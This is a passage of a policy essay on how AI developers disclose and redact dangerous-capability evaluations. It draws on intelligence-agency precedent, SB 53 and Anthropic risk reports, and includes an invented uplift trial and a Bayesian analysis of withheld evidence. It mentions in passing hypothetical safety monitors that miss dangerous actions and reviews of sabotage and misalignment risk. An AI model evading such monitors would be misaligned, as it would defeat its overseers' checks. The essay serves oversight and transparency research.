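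The order also lets members of the public challenge a classification decision by asking an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel's members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, ODNI and the national security adviser's staff. They see the full text and can overrule the agency, which may then appeal only to the president.

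The panel at least partly overruled agencies on most of the documents it decided in its first two decades. That suggests an agency's first answer is often too cautious, although people probably appeal the most doubtful refusals. The panel is too slow to be a model for AI, since appeals wait several years, and all its members work for the executive branch.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act imply a similar limit, though they don't mention embarrassment. A redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, and hiding a mistake isn't among them. But protecting trade secrets is. In California, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Even a record of failed experiments can qualify, because it would save a competitor from repeating them.

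Suppose a company's safety monitor misses 40 percent of the dangerous actions in a test, and the company blacks out the figure. The order would forbid a federal agency from doing this to hide a failure, and a historian could take the case to the panel. The company can argue that rivals would learn from the figure which monitoring method to avoid. That may be true even if the company's real motive was to avoid embarrassment. A researcher who suspects that motive can write to the attorney general, who has no duty to investigate.

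### Arguments over broad redaction

Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reports that, before SB 53 took effect, developers were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that the companies were "basically already doing these things".

Martinez objects in a law review article that developers often license confidential information from other companies and could breach those agreements by disclosing it. Martinez adds that SB 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, not what they send to the state. The law's wording supports part of this concern, because it protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and doesn't mention a supplier's. But a developer could probably still redact a supplier's secret to comply with trade secret law. Developers also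 write the summaries they send to the state, so they can usually leave such details out.

A stronger argument is that trade secrets are property. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution can entitle a company to compensation if the government discloses secrets the company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A state that forced developers to publish their training methods could expect a long lawsuit. Keeping some secrets also matters for safety. For example, Anthropic withheld measurements from METR's study because they could speed up other developers.

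Critics can still object that nobody independent checks whether a redaction is necessary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification will be difficult while the state receives only summaries written by the developers.

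The arguments for secrecy are mostly about publishing details, and they are much weaker as arguments against showing those details to an official who must keep them confidential. The EU already requires this confidential disclosure. It creates a risk of leaks, since one office would hold the secrets of many competitors, and it helps only if the office has staff who can recognize a weak test. A law could also require companies to publish a redacted version and give the government the full text, so that the government can check the reasons a company gives the public for each redaction.

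SB 53 may also unintentionally give large developers a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. A framework that commits a developer to "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than one that names a test, a passing score and a deadline.

### Redactions under the new laws

By early December 2026, no redaction that a developer expressly justified under SB 53 had attracted public attention. Such a redaction may exist in a long model report that few people have read, but the law also favors summaries, so developers often don't need to redact. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the EU's Code doesn't require developers to explain what they remove from their public summaries.

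The best-known redactions are in documents that companies publish under their own policies. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic marked and explained the cuts in its October 2025 report on sabotage. It published another redacted risk report in August 2026, after the law took effect, but the California rule applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose, which covers computer attacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. A company's duty to justify redactions in a risk report could therefore depend on whether the law required it to publish the report.

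## Applying the record to a dangerous-capability evaluation

Developers cannot apply the lessons of the intelligence cases unchanged. An agency assesses an adversary, while a developer assesses a product it sells, so they have different reasons to slant their findings.

### Incentives to understate and to exaggerate

If a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may have to add safeguards, postpone the launch or answer questions from customers and officials. This gives the developer a reason to understate danger, so anyone reviewing its test report should look first for understatement, for example in Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled its research speed.

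This incentive can affect the threshold as well as the measurement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people who want to cause harm to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same finding might have met the old one. The new wording may be better, since "significantly help" is vague, but readers who are told only that a model is below the threshold won't know that the definition changed.

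Developers have a reason to exaggerate too. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning about AI can be both "alarmist and advertising", because a technology that could end civilization can surely do office work. This argument is about who benefits from warnings and does not show that any of them is false. One of Serazio's examples is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but someone who is leaving has less to gain from advertising the company.

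The two incentives probably affect different kinds of statements. A general claim that AI will soon be very powerful attracts investors and requires little of the company, while a finding that its latest model has crossed a threshold creates work. If so, a developer's speeches will tend to be bolder than its test reports. Readers should check whether the speeches give evidence for their claims and whether the reports omit doubts about their findings.

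### What outsiders can test

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, whereas newspaper readers in 2002 had no way to test the claim that Iraq had chemical weapons. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) put chemistry questions to four models, then rewrote the questions as requests that an attacker might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the most knowledgeable and complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with fewer than 15 percent. But the researchers couldn't get versions of the models without safeguards, so they had to estimate dangerous knowledge from questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

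Outsiders cannot do even this with a model that only the developer's staff use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its employees "heavily used" Model 2, an unreleased model it considered more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The public has to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of what Model 2 can do.

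Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. METR's publication of these figures let outsiders draw their own conclusions. Cotra, working from the public text, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though the company had said only that it might do so soon.

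The August report also gave readers some warning. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as writing that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. That warning was weaker than the private statement that the company might already have exceeded a factor of two.

Even a thorough test can't show that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluations set only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model that fails a task for one group of testers might still be capable of it. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Such improvements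 increase what people can do with a released model, whereas a better way of observing a foreign arsenal doesn't make the arsenal larger.

AI findings therefore go out of date within months, sometimes without any change to the model, whereas the 2007 judgment on Iran's weapons program was still worth checking eight years later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial ran from June to August 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before it ended, and the results appeared the following February. The researchers caution that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

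### Quiet successes

In November 1961, seven months after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy told CIA staff that their successes were "unheralded" and their failures "trumpeted" (*Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*). *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 essay in Foreign Affairs, adds that failures prompt inquiries, which by their nature propose solutions whether or not the problem can be solved. The published record therefore overrepresents failures and probably makes the remedies look more effective than they are.

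Famous cases are a poor guide to causes because failed assessments are investigated more often than successful ones. Suppose investigators examine ten failed assessments and find that nine lost their caveats before reaching the public. If nine out of ten successful assessments also lost their caveats, but nobody investigated them, dropping caveats would look like a cause of failure even though it was just as common among the successes.

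Researchers need to study ordinary cases as well as notorious ones. Mandel and Barnes did this for Canadian intelligence forecasts, using about six years of one unit's reports. Analysts had put 94 percent of the events that Mandel and Barnes scored on the correct side of even odds. The sample is still incomplete, since about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had defined the event too vaguely. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of sanitized documents and compared each with its original.

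Some findings don't depend on how the cases came to light. For example, the Iraq White Paper misreported the classified estimate, whatever troops later found in Iraq. But the famous cases can't show how often such errors happen or how much harm they usually do. Successful secrecy is also missing from the record, since nobody can identify an attack that a withheld detail prevented.

The AI record is skewed differently, toward developers that publish more. Many of the best-documented examples concern Anthropic, largely because it publishes long risk reports and has let METR read private versions. When a company publishes only a sentence, critics have little to compare. Ranking developers by the number of known discrepancies would therefore reward those that publish least.

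### An invented trial

In this invented case, a developer recruits 80 people with no laboratory training to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous biological procedure. Forty use the developer's model and a web search, and forty use only a web search. Before the trial, the developer set its threshold at an uplift of 15 percentage points. Nine people succeed with the model and four without it.

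uplift = 9/40 − 4/40 = 0.225 − 0.100 = 0.125

standard error = √(0.225 × 0.775 / 40 + 0.100 × 0.900 / 40) ≈ 0.081

95% interval = 0.125 ± 1.96 × 0.081 ≈ −0.03 to 0.28

The standard error is roughly how far the result would vary by chance if the developer repeated the trial with new people. The measured uplift is 12.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 28 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes the 15-point threshold, and its upper end is nearly twice that threshold. If the developer considered every size of uplift equally plausible before the trial, it should now believe there is about a 38 percent chance that the true uplift is above 15 points.

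The trial was too small for its purpose. If the true uplift were exactly at the developer's threshold of 15 points, with success rates of 10 and 25 percent, a trial of this size would show a significant difference only about 44 percent of the time. The developer would therefore report "no significant uplift" more often than not. At the observed success rates, the trial would need more than 1,600 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 15 points.

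Real trials have the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices for eight weeks and gave half of them AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. They designed the trial assuming that 40.4 percent of the AI group and 18.8 percent of the others would complete the three core tasks. Only 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so with AI, and 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had 10 people in one group and 47 in the other.

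"No significant difference" accurately summarizes the main result of the 153-person trial, but it omits that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also omits a combined analysis, done after the researchers had seen the data, which suggested that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also shows that it matters whether a threshold is set in percentage points or as a ratio. By the formula above, the interval for the core tasks runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, which would rule out an uplift of 15 points. As a ratio, however, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from one quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a model can double the success rate and still add only a few points. A developer that chooses between points and ratios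 after seeing the results can therefore often pick whichever gives the rating it prefers.

### Three public versions

The shortest public version of the invented trial would be: "We tested the model on a biological task and found no significant uplift." This is statistically true, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "large". Meta made a similar claim about its Llama 3.1 model. Bowen and colleagues quote the company as saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" and criticize the statement as vague. Readers can't tell from such a sentence whether the evaluators ruled out a dangerous uplift or ran a trial too small to find one.

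Vague words can mislead presidents as well as the public. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, a military planner put the odds of success at about 30 percent but let the written advice call them "a fair chance", which Kennedy took as encouragement.

A second version could reveal too much by naming the laboratory procedure, identifying the stage at which people without the model gave up, quoting the advice that got others past it, and reprinting the most effective prompts. The developer might publish all this in a sincere attempt at openness. But under the marginal-uplift test, it should withhold these details because they would help an attacker and the public can judge the conclusion without them. This version could also run to several pages and still omit the threshold and the interval, making it more dangerous than the single sentence and no easier to challenge.

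A third version might read:

> We tested whether our model helps people without laboratory training carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous biological procedure. Nine of 40 people succeeded with the model and a web search, and 4 of 40 with a web search alone, a difference of 12.5 percentage points (95 percent interval −3 to 28). We had set our threshold at 15 points before the trial. The true uplift is probably below the threshold, but we have low confidence in this judgment because the trial was too small to rule out a much larger uplift. The trial covered one procedure, only novices, and the model as it was on March 1, with refusals switched off. Two of our seven assessors, both virologists, would treat the threshold as crossed. We removed the name and stages of the procedure and the most effective prompts to prevent misuse, and our method for switching off refusals because it is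 a trade secret. None of these removals affects the figures above.

"Probably" is accurate on the US agencies' scale, because a 62 percent chance of being below the threshold falls between 55 and 80 percent. The confidence level has its own sentence, as Directive 203 requires.

Each redaction also has its own reason. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) explains that the company removed text either because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or because it was commercially sensitive and had no "commensurate public benefit". This general notice is useful, especially since Anthropic also asked METR and an internal review team whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers would learn more if the report stated which of the two reasons applied to each redaction.

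The third version still carries some risk. An attacker could learn from it that the model may help a novice, a mild attention hazard, although it doesn't identify the procedure or describe it as easy. A journalist could also report only the 28. The third version also doesn't settle whether to launch the model. Because there is a 38 percent chance that the model is above the threshold, the developer could reasonably treat it as having crossed it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

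### What readers can infer from missing evidence

Suppose instead that the developer announces only that it has finished its assessment and withholds the evidence. Readers can still learn something from that choice if they have some idea of when developers withhold evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much they learn.

Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The reader thinks that developers withhold the evidence in 80 percent of cases where a model has crossed it and in 40 percent of cases where it hasn't, because developers also have trade secrets and deadlines.

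chance of crossing, given withheld evidence = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

Now an outside evaluator reads the private evidence. Suppose this attester supports a claim of "not crossed" in 10 percent of cases in which the model has crossed and 90 percent of cases in which it hasn't. If the attester supports the claim, the chance falls to about 5 percent:

(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

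The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary models:

| Situation | Crossed | Not crossed | Share crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Developer withholds the evidence | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Evidence withheld, attester supports the claim | 16 | 288 | 5% |
| Evidence withheld, attester declines to support it | 144 | 32 | 82% |

If the attester still supports 90 percent of true claims but also supports more false ones, the result weakens quickly:

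| Share of false claims that the attester supports | Chance of crossing after an attestation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 33% |

In the bottom row, the attestation is worthless, because the attester approves true and false claims equally often.

An honest attester can still be unreliable. For example, METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August 2026 report using only the company's internal text, and a reviewer who reads only the developer's argument will catch faulty reasoning more easily than faulty data. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this limit, described the review as relatively lightweight, and noted that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part. They added that Anthropic had made no redactions and that their conclusions had not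 changed during the company's review. Readers can therefore give the review less weight than one based on the underlying evidence.

A veto can also hide the attester's refusal. In the example, learning of that refusal should raise a reader's estimate to 82 percent. Readers who see no attestation can't tell whether an evaluator refused to give one or was never asked.

All the rates in this example are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the attester's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's reasons for withholding evidence. Readers of real reports make similar guesses less formally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Someone who thought such omissions likely could find the same 186 pages less reassuring.

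A developer can make its silence less informative by withholding the same items for every model, whatever the tests show. The two withholding rates would then be equal, and the reader's estimate would stay at 20 percent. This policy avoids a sudden drop in publication that could alert attackers, but it doesn't reassure anyone. The reliable attester's support would then lower the estimate to about 3 percent.

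### Release decisions in order

A developer can make some of these decisions fairly only before it knows the results, so the list begins before the test:

1. **Fix the threshold, its units and the size of the trial.** If the company later rewords the threshold, it should report the result under both wordings. Anthropic's change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" shows how the same finding could otherwise receive a different rating.

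2. **Write the private assessment for outsiders.** The authors of the 2007 Iran estimate expected it to stay secret and put their definition of "program" in a footnote, but the key judgments were public within a week.

3. **Compare the private and public texts sentence by sentence.** The Iraq White Paper shows what happens when the words for doubt disappear. The British 45-minute claim is a reason to check for missing explanations too.

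4. **Publish the numbers and assumptions behind the rating.** Britain's pandemic planners compared death tolls that rested on different assumptions about the response. The invented trial likewise needs its comparison group, interval and test conditions.

5. **Report dissent, with the dissenters' expertise.** Readers of the White Paper did not learn that the government's nuclear experts doubted the claim about Iraq's aluminum tubes. In 2017, by contrast, the NSA's lower confidence gave the public an early clue about which judgment was weakest.

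6. **Judge hazardous details one at a time.** The H5N1 dispute and the Iraqi nuclear papers posted online both support separating the finding from the instructions. If the case for secrecy depends on a factual claim, such as the lack of a treatment for the "type H" toxin, an independent laboratory should check it in confidence.

7. **Give a reason for each redaction, and refuse to redact for embarrassment.** The CIA withheld for more than a decade a passage that undercut the claim of a meeting in Prague, although it identified no source.

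8. **Let an outsider see the evidence and publish a verdict.** METR's varying terms show that the right to describe what is missing matters as much as access. Someone other than the report's authors should also be able to order the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not done so when The Next Web examined the August report.

9. **Publish while people can still act, and date the finding.** For a model like Anthropic's Model 2, that means soon after staff begin using it. The US warnings about Ukraine came early enough for allies to plan, but early publication does not guarantee belief. President Zelensky answered that he knew the details "deeper than any other president", as New Humanist's *The future of spycraft* recalls.

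10. **Set a date for a fuller release, and score the predictions.** The fuller Iraq estimate appeared more than 12 years after the vote on the war. A developer could commit to reviewing its redactions after six months and, as the Canadian study did with intelligence forecasts, publish how often its earlier judgments had been right.
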